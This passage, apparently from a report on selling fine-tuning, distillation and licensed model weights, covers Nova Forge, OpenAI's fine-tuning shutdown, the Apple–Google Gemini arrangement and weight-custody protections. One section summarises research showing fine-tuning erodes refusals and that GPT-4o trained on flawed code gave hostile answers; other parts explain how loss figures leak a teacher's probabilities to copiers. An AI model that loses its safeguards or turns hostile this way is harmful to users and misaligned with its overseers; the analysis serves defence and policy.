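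Subscription fees alone can hardly be Amazon's reason for selling Forge. A thousand subscriptions would bring in $100 million a year, while *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) puts Amazon's forecast capital spending for 2026 at $220 billion. Amazon probably gains more from the training and daily use that Forge customers then have to buy from AWS.

Whether customers can export the finished model depends partly on how they train it. In multi-turn reinforcement learning, a model practises whole tasks with many steps. AWS's *Restricted Model Packages* says that customers who train a model this way receive an identifier for it but cannot download, export or view the model itself, which works only inside authorised AWS services.

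For other methods, AWS describes where it keeps the model but does not state a general ban on export. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on SageMaker HyperPod*, customers who train on HyperPod, its system for large training runs, get checkpoints in storage that AWS manages and encrypts with its own keys. They can test those checkpoints or run them on Bedrock. However, the sample code in AWS's *Announcing Amazon SageMaker Inference for custom Amazon Nova models* loads a model from what looks like the customer's own storage. Some customers may therefore handle the model files, though AWS only shows the models running on its own machines. Info-Tech Research Group found no export mechanism in AWS's documentation.

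AWS also promises that "every model you build stays yours". For a Nova model, this seems to mean that nobody else may use it, since AWS offers no way to run it elsewhere.

### Why is OpenAI closing its service?

OpenAI announced on 7 May 2026 that it was winding down self-serve fine-tuning. It immediately barred organisations that had never used the service from starting training jobs. On 2 July it also barred those that had not sent a request to a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027.

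In *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, Sawers (2026) quotes OpenAI's email to developers explaining the decision. OpenAI said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting has become cheaper and faster, and that fewer customers need fine-tuning. It did not mention theft or distillation.

OpenAI's old prices support the argument about cost. In 2024, it charged $25 per million tokens to train GPT-4o, and $3.75 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens to use the fine-tuned model. The ordinary GPT-4o cost a third less to use, at $2.50 and $10, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan favorite GPT-4o model*. Fine-tuning could still save money because a fine-tuned model needs fewer instructions. OpenAI reported that the recruitment site Indeed shortened its prompts by 80% after fine-tuning an earlier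 model.

Suppose a customer sends 1 billion input tokens a month and receives 200 million output tokens, and fine-tuning would remove 80% of the input because it consists of repeated instructions. OpenAI also discounts repeated text that it has stored from earlier requests. At the prices that VentureBeat listed in late 2025, the monthly bills would be:

| Model and prompts | Monthly bill |
|---|---|
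| GPT-4o, long prompts at full price | $4,500 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o, short prompts | $3,750 |
| GPT-4o, long prompts with repeated text stored | $3,500 |
| GPT-5.1, long prompts with repeated text stored | $2,350 |

Fine-tuning saves $750 a month compared with the first row. Three training passes over 10 million tokens of examples would also cost $750, so the training would pay for itself in a month. Once OpenAI stores the repeated instructions, the saving disappears, and GPT-5.1, a newer model, costs much less even with long prompts. The comparison assumes that OpenAI stores all the repeated text and that GPT-5.1 gives answers of the same length. It also ignores quality, the reason many customers paid for fine-tuning.

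Rinat Abdullin, who founded the AI consultancy BitGN, wrote on LinkedIn that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow for both vendors and users. Laurie Voss of Arize, which monitors AI systems, says a few companies, such as the coding firms Cursor and Cognition, train models more than ever, with their own specialists and chips, while most others improve the prompts and tools around a model. If Voss is right, a self-serve fine-tuning product suits neither group, because the companies that train models want more control than it offers and the others no longer need it.

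### What other developers offer

In May, Sawers reported that Google still offered managed fine-tuning of Gemini through Vertex AI, its cloud platform, and that Anthropic's Claude could be fine-tuned through Amazon's Bedrock. In December, Herrera described Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft as makers of closed models that other companies cannot fine-tune. That is too broad for OpenAI, whose existing customers can still fine-tune its models until January. The two accounts of Claude might both be right if only an old model was ever available. The one Amazon opened to fine-tuning in 2024 was Claude 3 Haiku, a small model even then.

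Microsoft has designed some of its own models for particular jobs, such as transcription, so customers get a specialised model without training one. Mistral, a French developer, publishes the weights of some models, including Mistral Large 4, so customers can adapt them without using Mistral's computers.

Developers with the strongest models seem the least willing to let customers train them. By May, according to a user in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, OpenAI offered supervised fine-tuning only for versions of GPT-4.1 and reinforcement fine-tuning only for o4-mini. Both came out in April 2025. Amazon gives Forge customers early access to new Nova models, but it has a smaller lead to protect. Nova had less than 5% of the business market for language models in a 2025 survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, cited by CNBC. Habibi similarly found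 that developers become less likely to release models openly as their lead in quality grows.

### What can a copier learn from the interface?

A provider that reports training loss may reveal probabilities that it hides from ordinary customers. For a single token, the loss is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token in the customer's example. In the earlier example about Canberra, a copier who uploads "Sydney" as the desired answer and sees a loss of 2.81 can calculate that q = e^(−2.81), or 0.06. The copier gets this figure from one example instead of estimating it by asking the same question hundreds or thousands of times.

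The training loss leaks useful information about the model only if the provider reports it precisely and for very few tokens at a time. An average over 10,000 tokens reveals almost nothing about any one of them. Training also changes the model, so only the first reported loss describes the original. A provider can prevent most of the leak by rounding the loss and setting a minimum batch size.

AWS openly provides some of this information. Its sample request to a custom Nova model is set to return the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at each position, so a student model could learn about both Canberra and Sydney. AWS charges for these models by the hour rather than by the token, so a copier who keeps the machine busy pays less per token.

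Reinforcement fine-tuning can expose more text. Nova Forge lets customers score the model's attempts in their own systems, for example with a chemistry program that rates molecular designs or a robot simulator that penalises collisions. The attempts therefore have to be sent to the customer. With 10,000 problems, eight attempts at each and 2,000 tokens per attempt, one round of training would produce 160 million tokens. Matching the 4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to distil R1 would take 25 such rounds. The customer chooses the problems and has a score for every attempt, so the data would be unusually well suited to training a student model.

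An honest customer also needs to see those attempts to score them. The provider could show only the final action, such as the proposed molecule, and withhold the reasoning. It could also compare the number of attempts with the size of the customer's stated project.

### How fine-tuning weakens safeguards

A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the same weights as its other skills, so training it for another purpose can weaken that tendency. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that fine-tuning on even common, harmless datasets made GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 less safe. A company that fine-tunes a model to serve its customers better may also make it more likely to help criminals.

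The effects can also spread far beyond the subject of the training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a chosen set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the training prompts explained that the flawed code was for a security class. Fine-tuning therefore seems to depend on what the examples imply about the purpose of an answer, as well as on the answer itself.

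These findings limit what a provider can achieve by screening uploads. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in 2023, it said it would check customers' training data with its moderation filter and GPT-4. Such checks can catch threats or weapons advice, but they are much less likely to catch ordinary customer service conversations that happen to make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, since the conversations themselves contain nothing harmful.

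Providers therefore also have to test the trained model. For GPT-4o, OpenAI said it continuously ran automated safety tests on fine-tuned versions and monitored how customers used them. A clean result gives limited reassurance, because a model that handles all of 300 dangerous requests correctly could still have a true failure rate as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A developer can spend months testing one general model, but it can hardly do the same for thousands of private versions.

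Amazon leaves more of the decision to the customer. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge*, the service includes tools for aligning a model with Amazon's safety guidelines during training and for filtering its answers afterwards. Mixing in Amazon's own data also helps preserve the model's safety training. But customers can adjust the safety settings, and AWS's *Nova Forge access and setup* describes customisable content moderation for two older Nova models. There are good reasons to allow this. For example, a model that moderates Reddit has to read abuse that a standard filter might block. The Nova team approves each subscription, so Amazon at least has a chance to ask why a customer needs weaker settings.

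### An investment that ends with the base model

OpenAI told customers in 2024 that fine-tuned models "remain entirely under your control", but customers can use them only while OpenAI runs the base model. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both on 14 January 2027, along with every model that customers had trained from them. A customer who trains a new version of GPT-4.1 on 6 January, the last permitted day, could lose it eight days later. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists an earlier shutdown date, 23 October 2026, for models trained from o4-mini.

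OpenAI also gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although its policy promises at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. OpenAI did not explain the shorter notice. In the May forum thread, one customer worried that they had wasted money on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, and another user told them they would probably get six months' notice. OpenAI suggests that some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but this is likely to suit large companies better than small ones.

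The training fee is often the smallest part of what the customer loses. In the example above it was $750, while a business might spend tens of thousands of dollars writing examples and checking results. The business keeps the examples and can use them to train another model, but it has to repeat the checks. If it stays with OpenAI, it can no longer train a replacement and has to put what it learned into prompts. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a user who creates fictional characters with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 objects that prompts and retrieved documents don't produce a consistent personality.

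This dependence protects a provider's revenue while the service lasts, because a customer who leaves has to do the work again. But customers who have lost one model may be reluctant to pay for another they cannot keep, and a user in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* complained that the closure hurt the main appeal of OpenAI's services. Some customers reduce this risk by working with more than one provider. Cosine, a start-up that built its Genie programming assistant on a fine-tuned GPT-4o in 2024, later helped Amazon design part of Nova Forge.

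Amazon has since responded to the complaint more directly by releasing the weights of Ergo, a model for software engineering and agentic work, on 1 December 2026 (Amazon, 2026). It said customers wanted to run models on their own hardware or customise them with their own data. Ergo scored 65.4% on Amazon's internal software engineering test, against 55.3% for GPT-5.5 and 85.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. A customer who loses a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 could probably move to a stronger base model that no provider can withdraw, although the best closed models remain well ahead.

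AWS also sells hosted fine-tuning of Ergo and other companies' open-weight models, including Google's Gemma, Nvidia's Nemotron and Alibaba's Qwen. It can earn money from fine-tuning even when anyone can download the weights, because many customers would rather rent chips and training software than manage their own. A developer without a cloud business has less to gain, since another host can offer the same service.

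### What the host can see and stop

A fine-tuning provider can learn more about its customers than an ordinary API provider can, because the uploaded examples show what a customer is trying to build. For instance, 100,000 prompts paired with Claude's answers would be a strong sign of distillation. How closely providers examine the uploads is less clear. Nova Forge customers run their models through private endpoints, and businesses that send confidential data may insist that nobody at the provider reads it.

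A version of GPT-4o that a customer fine-tuned in 2024 keeps GPT-4o's weaknesses, plus any that the fine-tuning added. The provider can still tighten the filters around it, but to give the customer the better safeguards of a newer base model, the provider would have to fine-tune that model on the customer's examples and test the result again. If the customer used reinforcement fine-tuning, the provider might also need access to the customer's scoring system.

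The provider can disable one customer's model, or retire a base model and end every version of it on the same day. A large upfront fee also makes it harder for a copier to replace a banned account. Someone who loses a Forge subscription has to pay another $100,000 and pass Amazon's approval again, whereas a fake API account might cost $10.

The customer keeps its own examples and scoring rules, every answer it has saved, and any probabilities and scored attempts the service returned. It can use these to train a student model, which would probably be better than one trained on the same number of ordinary answers. The customer does not get the base model's weights unless the provider puts readable model files in storage that the customer controls.

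## Can the right to distil a model be sold?

A company that fine-tunes a hosted model loses the fine-tuned version when the provider retires the base model. Under a distillation licence, the company can use the provider's model to train a separate student model and, if the contract allows, keep the student. The company has to supply the student's base model and the computing power.

### What does a licence add to an API contract?

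An API customer may generally use a model's answers in its own business but may not train a competing model on them. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, says in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that academics and other outside researchers often distil commercial models anyway, and that most people accept this if the researchers don't intend to compete. A distillation licence lifts the ban for a particular buyer. It can also include material that ordinary customers don't get, such as full reasoning traces and token probabilities.

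Permission to distil a model may, alone, be worth less than it seems. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that US copyright doesn't protect text without enough human authorship, and that trade secret law hardly covers answers that any account holder can get. Breaking a provider's terms is not generally a computer crime, although using false accounts to get around a ban might be. A developer's claim against someone who copies openly therefore rests mainly on the contract.

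Sokhansanj thinks hidden reasoning and token probabilities would make a stronger trade secret case, but in July there was no evidence that copiers were getting them. OpenAI has since described a campaign that extracted hidden reasoning. The law may therefore give the most protection to the material developers hide, which buyers also can't easily get without a licence.

### Students that stay on the provider's platform

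Some cloud services already sell a limited form of distillation. In AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Model Distillation*, the customer picks a teacher model and a student model and supplies prompts from its own work. The service collects the teacher's responses and fine-tunes the student on them. AWS says the resulting models cost up to 75% less than the originals and lose less than 2% of their accuracy on some tasks, such as answering questions from retrieved documents.

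AWS's *Prerequisites for model distillation* limits customers to student models that AWS has paired with the teacher. According to AWS, customers also had to buy reserved capacity on Bedrock to use the finished student during the service's preview. A customer that cuts its monthly bill from $100,000 to $25,000 through distillation spends less on the teacher but still pays AWS.

OpenAI built similar tools that let developers store answers from a large OpenAI model such as GPT-4o, fine-tune a smaller one on them and test the result. It has been closing these tools in stages, and has scheduled the testing platform to shut on 30 November 2026, a few weeks before self-serve fine-tuning ends.

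These tools suit a business that wants a cheaper model for a narrow job. They are of little use to a company that wants to run the student model on its own servers or on a phone. That company needs a licence to keep the model.

### The Apple and Google agreement

The best-known example of such a licence may be Google's agreement with Apple, though the companies have confirmed only part of it. In a joint statement on 12 January 2026 (Google, 2026), they announced a multi-year collaboration in which Apple would base the next generation of its Foundation Models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. The Foundation Models power Siri and other Apple features, which would still run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, its system for processing requests on servers without storing users' data.

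Apple and Google gave no price for the deal and did not mention distillation. Bloomberg reported in late 2025 that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026). At Claude Opus 5.5's list price, that would buy 50 trillion output tokens a year, or 12,500 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. Apple is therefore presumably paying for much more than training examples, so the figure is a poor guide to what the right to distil would cost by itself.

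The claim about distillation comes from a March report in The Information, a technology news site. Gruber (2026), who writes about Apple, quotes its statement that Apple has "complete access to the Gemini model in its own data center facilities". An unnamed person with direct knowledge of the arrangement said Apple could use this access to make smaller models. MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini* adds that Apple can train those models on Gemini's answers and reasoning. Apple can also edit Gemini itself, but has had some trouble because Google tuned it for chatbots and coding.

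It isn't clear whose data centres the report was referring to. Google has either supplied Gemini's weights to Apple, if the data centres were Apple's, or given Apple unusually deep access to a model Google still hosts, if they were Google's. Gruber wasn't surprised by the access, because Apple had already secured the right to run Gemini-based models in its own data centres.

In June, Apple described five models that it had "custom-built in collaboration with Google":

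| Model | Where it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | Apple devices | general tasks, with 3 billion parameters |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | Apple's more powerful devices | voices and dictation, among other tasks, with 20 billion parameters, of which 1 to 4 billion work at a time |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Apple's servers | general tasks that need a larger model |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Apple's servers | creating and editing images |
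| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips in Google Cloud | complex reasoning and work with software tools |

Apple's technical description says that all five models were built from a common foundation and that Apple trained them on Google's TPU chips, using data that included synthetic text. It doesn't mention Gemini or distillation. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple says it used "the technologies behind" Gemini. Stan (2026), in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*, reported that Siri runs on a custom Gemini model. Apple's wording could describe a distilled student, an adapted Google model or some mixture of the two.

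One technical clue comes from *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026), which tested Core Advanced from the outside and found that it divides text into tokens using the same 262,144-entry vocabulary as Gemma 3, Google's open-weight model. A student model learns most easily from a teacher's probabilities when both use the same vocabulary, because otherwise their lists of token probabilities don't line up. The shared vocabulary is consistent with distillation from a Google model, but Apple could also have started from Google's weights or adopted only the public vocabulary.

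Apple's tests don't show how much Google contributed. Human graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud to Apple's 2025 server model on 64.7% of prompts and preferred the older model on 8.7%, but Apple also changed the design and greatly expanded the training. It did not publish a comparison with Gemini.

### Why a lawful buyer may get a better student

A copier usually has to train its student on text that the teacher wrote. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) calls this off-policy distillation and contrasts it with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes and the teacher judges the student's own words. For each token i that the student writes, a common measure of the error is

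log q(i) − log p(i)

where q(i) is the student's probability for the token and p(i) is the teacher's. In the earlier example, the teacher gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.90 and "Sydney" 0.06. Suppose the student gives them 0.40 and 0.50. If it writes "Sydney", the error is 2.12, and training makes that choice less likely. If it writes "Canberra", the error is −0.81, and training makes that choice more likely.

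When the teacher scores each token of a student's attempt, an attempt of 2,000 tokens yields 2,000 corrections, while a pass-or-fail test yields one. The corrections also apply to mistakes the student actually makes. To use this method, a copier would need the teacher's probabilities for the words the student chose, which developers of closed models rarely sell. A licensed buyer with enough access can get these probabilities and can also train the student to match the teacher's internal activations.

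A buyer that runs the teacher on its own machines can also use it to grade the student during reinforcement learning. In *Open models recap*, Lambert says that a large run involves millions of attempts, perhaps 20 to 40 million in one recent case, and that grading them through an API would be extremely expensive and slow. If 30 million attempts averaged 50,000 tokens each, reading them once would cost $6 million at Opus 5.5's input price. Apple could easily afford that, so the delay may matter more than the cost for a large company.

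Better access to a teacher model may not produce a much better student model. Lambert says that even with an API that returned the full reasoning of Claude or Gemini, he wouldn't know whether training on it would improve his institute's Olmo model. A cautious buyer would ask for a trial, or for help from the teacher model's engineers, before paying a large fee.

### Sequoia's proposal for paid training rights

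Sequoia Capital wants American developers to sell "structured training rights" to verified Western and allied companies. The developer could meter and audit the training, limit it to certain abilities, and use an older model as the teacher instead of its best one. It could withhold the most sensitive biological and cyber abilities. Buyers could keep the student models private or release them openly. If developers don't create such a market voluntarily, the government could eventually require access as a condition of major federal AI contracts.

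Dean Meyer and Konstantine Buhler, who wrote the proposal for Sequoia Capital, are not neutral. Venture capital firms own shares in start-ups, which would be among the main buyers, and cheaper training would make those start-ups more valuable. Meyer and Buhler also praise Reflection, an American start-up that plans to build open models.

Others support easier distillation but disagree about payment. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, praises Meyer and Buhler's article but proposes a law that would bar developers from forbidding distillation, at least by US companies, and in return confirm that developers may collect training data under fair use. Willison (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, calls the proposal interesting and says it could help American open models compete. Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026)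 quotes Garry Tan in favour of "an American distillation regime". Tan runs the start-up investor Y Combinator and has much the same interest as Sequoia.

Lambert would like to support Thompson's conclusion but rejects one of his reasons, that distillation matters more as reinforcement learning grows. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests a different bargain, in which developers would get antitrust protection to cooperate against distillation and other threats. In exchange, they would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations.

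Either plan would reduce what a developer could charge for a licence to distil its model. Thompson's proposed law would make this permission free, so the developer could sell only extra access, such as reasoning traces and probabilities. Under the Manhattan Institute's plan, buyers could study the published weights of an older model, unless that model's licence forbade it.

Sequoia's proposed delay has a similar effect. If a buyer got access to a teacher six months after its release and needed three months to train a student, the student would appear nine months after the teacher. Free Chinese models lag by seven months on average, so they might already match the teacher by then. A two-month delay would put the student ahead of them, but the developer would be licensing the teacher while it could still charge a premium for it. A six-month delay might still suit defence contractors and others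 who avoid Chinese models because, as Sequoia points out, a buyer can't prove that a model has no hidden backdoor even with its weights.

### Would licensing reduce copying?

Licensing would do little to stop the Chinese laboratories. They couldn't buy a licence, so they would have the same reasons to copy. Sequoia accepts that enforcement would have to continue. Licensing might have more effect on American companies that now distil covertly or use Chinese models as teachers, because it would give them a lawful alternative.

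Selling the right to distil could also help the excluded copiers. If a buyer released its student openly, anyone could download it and train on its answers without a fake account. A ban on open release would prevent this but would defeat one of Sequoia's main aims, which is to give Western companies open models that don't depend on China.

A student model can also be exposed to copying without an open release. Simon found that any script on a Mac with Apple's new software can send requests to Core Advanced, which runs on the Mac. Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering, but a copier could collect answers without needing an API account, which the developer might ban. The loss to Google is probably small. Core Advanced came last of four models on 20 mathematics problems, and Apple tells app developers not to use it for code or logical reasoning, two of the abilities copiers most want. AFM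 3 Cloud Pro would be a better teacher, but Apple keeps it on servers.

Metering would also have weaknesses. A developer can count the tokens it sends a buyer, but the buyer could train a second student on the same tokens or pass them to someone else. An auditor would need to inspect the buyer's training records to check for this. Limits by subject would be even harder to enforce. The Frontier Model Forum warns that distilling advanced coding ability can increase cybersecurity risk, so a student distilled under a licence that covers programming but excludes hacking might still learn some of both.

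### Do the safeguards carry over?

A student model trained under licence could lack the teacher's safeguards, just as a covert copy can. If the buyer trains it only on useful answers, with no refusals, it has little chance to learn when to refuse. Sokhansanj thinks researchers still need to study whether distillation transfers safeguards or strips them away, and suggests that a US government testing centre do this.

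Apple says it trained its models for safety in several languages, added separate guardrail models and had native speakers refine its tests for harmful answers. Simon found two safety models on the Mac, each with about 300 million parameters, running separately from Core Advanced. Apple can therefore update them without retraining the main model. A licence could require other buyers to take similar steps and pass an independent test before release, though a start-up might find that expensive.

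### Who controls the student?

When a student model stays on the provider's platform, the provider has much the same control over it as over a fine-tuned model. The provider can filter requests, suspend the customer or shut down the student model. The customer keeps its prompts and any answers it has saved.

If the buyer keeps the student, the developer can see only the requests made to the teacher during training, and only if it hosts the teacher. It can't see how people later use the student unless the contract requires reports. Apple promises that Private Cloud Compute doesn't share users' data with anyone, including Apple, and it extends this promise to Google's data centres by using hardware that protects data while it is being processed. Google therefore shouldn't be able to read requests to AFM 3 Cloud Pro, even though the model runs on its computers.

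Apple also decides which safeguards its models have. Its devices accept only server software that Apple has approved, so Google can't make a filter stricter on its own. The developer of any other licensed teacher model would be similarly limited unless the contract gave it a right to demand changes.

Google could presumably stop hosting AFM 3 Cloud Pro or end Apple's access to Gemini if the contract allowed it, but it has no evident way to disable the models already on people's phones and Macs. Other developers could cut off a buyer's access to the teacher model, but they would need a court or the buyer's cooperation to stop the use of a student model that had already been trained.

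If the arrangement ended badly, the buyer would still have the student model and any answers, traces and probabilities it had saved from the teacher, which could be enough to train another student. If Google did put Gemini in Apple's own data centres, Apple may also have a copy of the teacher.

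## What happens to control when weights are licensed?

Google may already have supplied Gemini's weights for Apple to run in Apple's own data centres, though neither company has confirmed it. Other developers openly place their models on computers they don't own. Some of their customers buy all their computing from one cloud company and want their AI from there too. Others, such as banks and public agencies, have rules that keep certain data inside their own buildings. Serving these customers brings in sales that developers would otherwise lose, but it also puts the weights in more places, where more people might gain access to them.

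### Four ways to place weights elsewhere

A developer can supply its weights to a cloud company, which runs the model in its own data centres and sells access. OpenAI's models joined Anthropic's on Amazon's Bedrock this year, and OpenAI (2026) reported on 1 December that they had grown faster there in under six months than any other provider's. Customers pay for what they use and never receive the weights. They must generally accept the developer's terms, including the ban on training competing models. Trust tiers can also carry over, as eligible Amazon customers can now get GPT-6 Cyber through Daybreak Red.

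A sealed installation puts the model in the customer's building without giving the customer access to the software that runs it. In 2025, TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described Gemini as the first leading closed model offered this way. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, the customer buys and maintains the hardware, while Google supplies and manages the software. The hardware is a Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, in an exact configuration that Google has certified, and a Google technician visits to install the model. Customers pay for one licence per server, with no charge per token, according to Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control*.

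Google Cloud lists only one model for this version, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which dates from 2025. Cirrascale, a cloud company that resells Gemini, also offers it on machines with no internet connection and advertises Google's most advanced models.

Anthropic followed in December 2026. Amazon announced in *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) that customers can run Claude in their own data centres through AWS AI Factories. Amazon installs and operates the machines, and the customer provides the space and power. Amazon says it meets security requirements set by Anthropic but doesn't publish them. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, reports that Claude Fable is available only in some regions and that Akbank, a Turkish bank, already uses the service, though Amazon says only that Akbank is looking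 to use it. KBY Technologies' *Claude On Premises* (2026) notes that Amazon hasn't said what the service will cost or which countries it will be sold in. OpenAI's models are coming to the same machines, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026).

A developer can also hand over the weights as ordinary files and rely on a contract. Contrary Research explains that Mistral lets anyone use its open-source models without restriction, but offers its "premier" models under either a research licence that forbids commercial use or a paid commercial licence. The Decoder's *EU's leading AI startup Mistral unveils Medium 3 and Le Chat Enterprise* reports that companies can use one of these premier models, Medium 3, through an API or host it themselves. Nothing technical stops a licensee from copying or altering ordinary files.

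Meta's Llama models are the best-known example of weights offered for public download under licence conditions. Llama 3.1 is free, but a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released needs separate permission from Meta. Products built on Llama 3.1 must display the words "Built with Llama", and Meta's use policy bans weapons development, among other things. Meta allows people to train other models on Llama 3.1's outputs, but the names of any they release must begin with "Llama".

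| Arrangement | Example | Where the weights are | What the buyer pays for | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud partner | GPT models on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon's data centres | use | no training of competing models |
| Sealed installation | Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud | the customer's site, in a protected machine | a server and its licence | runs only on certified hardware, with Google's software |
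| Plain files | Mistral's premier models | the customer's own computers | a commercial licence | no commercial use without payment |
| Public download | Llama 3.1 | anywhere | nothing | rules on company size, naming and use |

### How confidential computing works

Encryption can protect a file while it is stored or sent over a network, but a computer ordinarily has to decrypt the file to use it. Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that a customer's prompts are readable in memory while a model processes them. The same is true of the weights, so whoever controls an ordinary machine can copy them. Confidential computing relies on chips that prevent others, including the machine's owner, from reading part of their memory.

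Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes how the security company OPAQUE uses such chips to control licensed weights. Its standard, called Weight Custody Manifest, works roughly as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the files to the customer. The key stays with a separate service, the key broker, which has a list of the conditions for releasing it.
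2. The customer starts the model's software inside the protected part of the machine. The software requests a random number from the broker, which is valid only once.
3. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the running software, which would change if anyone had altered the program. It signs the fingerprint together with the random number and a temporary encryption key.
4. The broker checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip whose certificate is still valid, and that the software is the approved version. The random number shows that the proof is new and not a recording of an earlier one.
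5. If everything matches, the broker sends the key to the weights, locked so that only this running copy of the software can open it. If anything differs, it sends nothing.
6. The software decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts answering requests.

The developer can withdraw access later. Withdrawing a key prevents the model from starting again, but a machine that is already running has the key in memory, so the software also needs to check in regularly. Google's installation does this through a constant connection. If it fails for more than 30 minutes, the model shuts down until the connection returns.

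OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The version that outsiders can try uses invented evidence and a placeholder key, and its 91 tests skip the graphics chip's cryptographic checks. Passing those tests shows that the program follows its own rules, but a developer would still have to test the actual machine before trusting it with an expensive model.

Most products of this kind protect the customer from the supplier. Cohere, a Canadian developer, added confidential computing to its Model Vault service so that it could not read its customers' data. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique describes the new standard as protecting "the model from the customer". A sealed installation has to do both. In its announcement, Amazon says much more about keeping prompts away from itself and Anthropic than about keeping Claude's weights away from the customer. Even so, Сизов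 (2026), in *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально*, reports Amazon's claim that its new security hardware, Nitro v7, is one reason Anthropic allowed Claude onto customers' sites.

### What the protection leaves open

If someone extracts a signing key from a chip, the broker cannot tell their signatures from genuine ones. Researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential computing chips, and OPAQUE cites that research but does not claim to have solved the problem. A customer with a server in its own basement has years of physical access to it, unlike a stranger on the internet. The proof also shows only which program is running, so if the approved program has a flaw, every installation has it. A developer's employee who can access the original weights or change the broker's conditions doesn't need to defeat the chip.

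Confidential computing does nothing to prevent distillation, and a licence that covers a whole server may make distillation cheaper. Dell promises customers use of Gemini "without limits, tracking or surprise costs". A server generating 5,000 tokens a second could produce 432 million a day, and would take a little over nine days to reach the 4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to distil R1. In the copying condition, p would be close to zero once the customer had paid for the licence, and the developer would have no logs to check for patterns that suggest distillation.

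The developer could reduce this risk by building into the sealed software either a daily usage limit or a detector that sends the developer only a warning, much as OpenAI's Private Safety Processing does for misuse. Honest customers would probably accept a limit well above their normal use. Some would refuse a detector, because they chose the sealed machine so that nothing would leave it.

### Two leaks that needed no hacker

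*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights and ranked potential attackers in five groups, from amateurs to the most capable states pursuing a top priority. It advised developers to keep all copies on a small number of closely guarded systems. Licensing conflicts with that advice, because each licensee that receives the weights as a plain file holds another copy, handled by its own staff. The developer's security is then only as good as the weakest licensee's. In the two best-known leaks, someone with legitimate access seems to have passed the files on.

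On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. It sent the weights to researchers who applied and promised not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous forum. Meta asked some websites to remove the weights, continued to approve researchers and defended its approach. In June, two US senators wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risks.

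Meta was not selling LLaMA, so it lost little revenue from the leak, but it could no longer decide who used the model or for what. In July 2023 it released Llama 2 for anyone to download and allowed most commercial use. By then the approval process for LLaMA was protecting very little, though the leak can't fully explain the change, since Meta also had commercial reasons to want outsiders building on its models.

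The second leak involved a paying customer. In January 2024 a model called miqu appeared online without explanation, and users noticed that it resembled Mistral's. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer (Dataconomy, 2024). The file was a quantised copy, stored at lower numerical precision to make it smaller, and it carried a watermark, which can help to trace a copy. In a statement reported by VentureBeat, Mensch said Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2 so that it could start working quickly with a few selected customers.

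The Decoder reports that in most early tests this old, compressed model equalled or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had published, and that in some it beat Mistral Medium, which the company sold only through its API. Anyone with suitable hardware could now run a similar model for free. Mensch suggested that whoever had posted the file might credit Mistral, but did not demand that it be removed.

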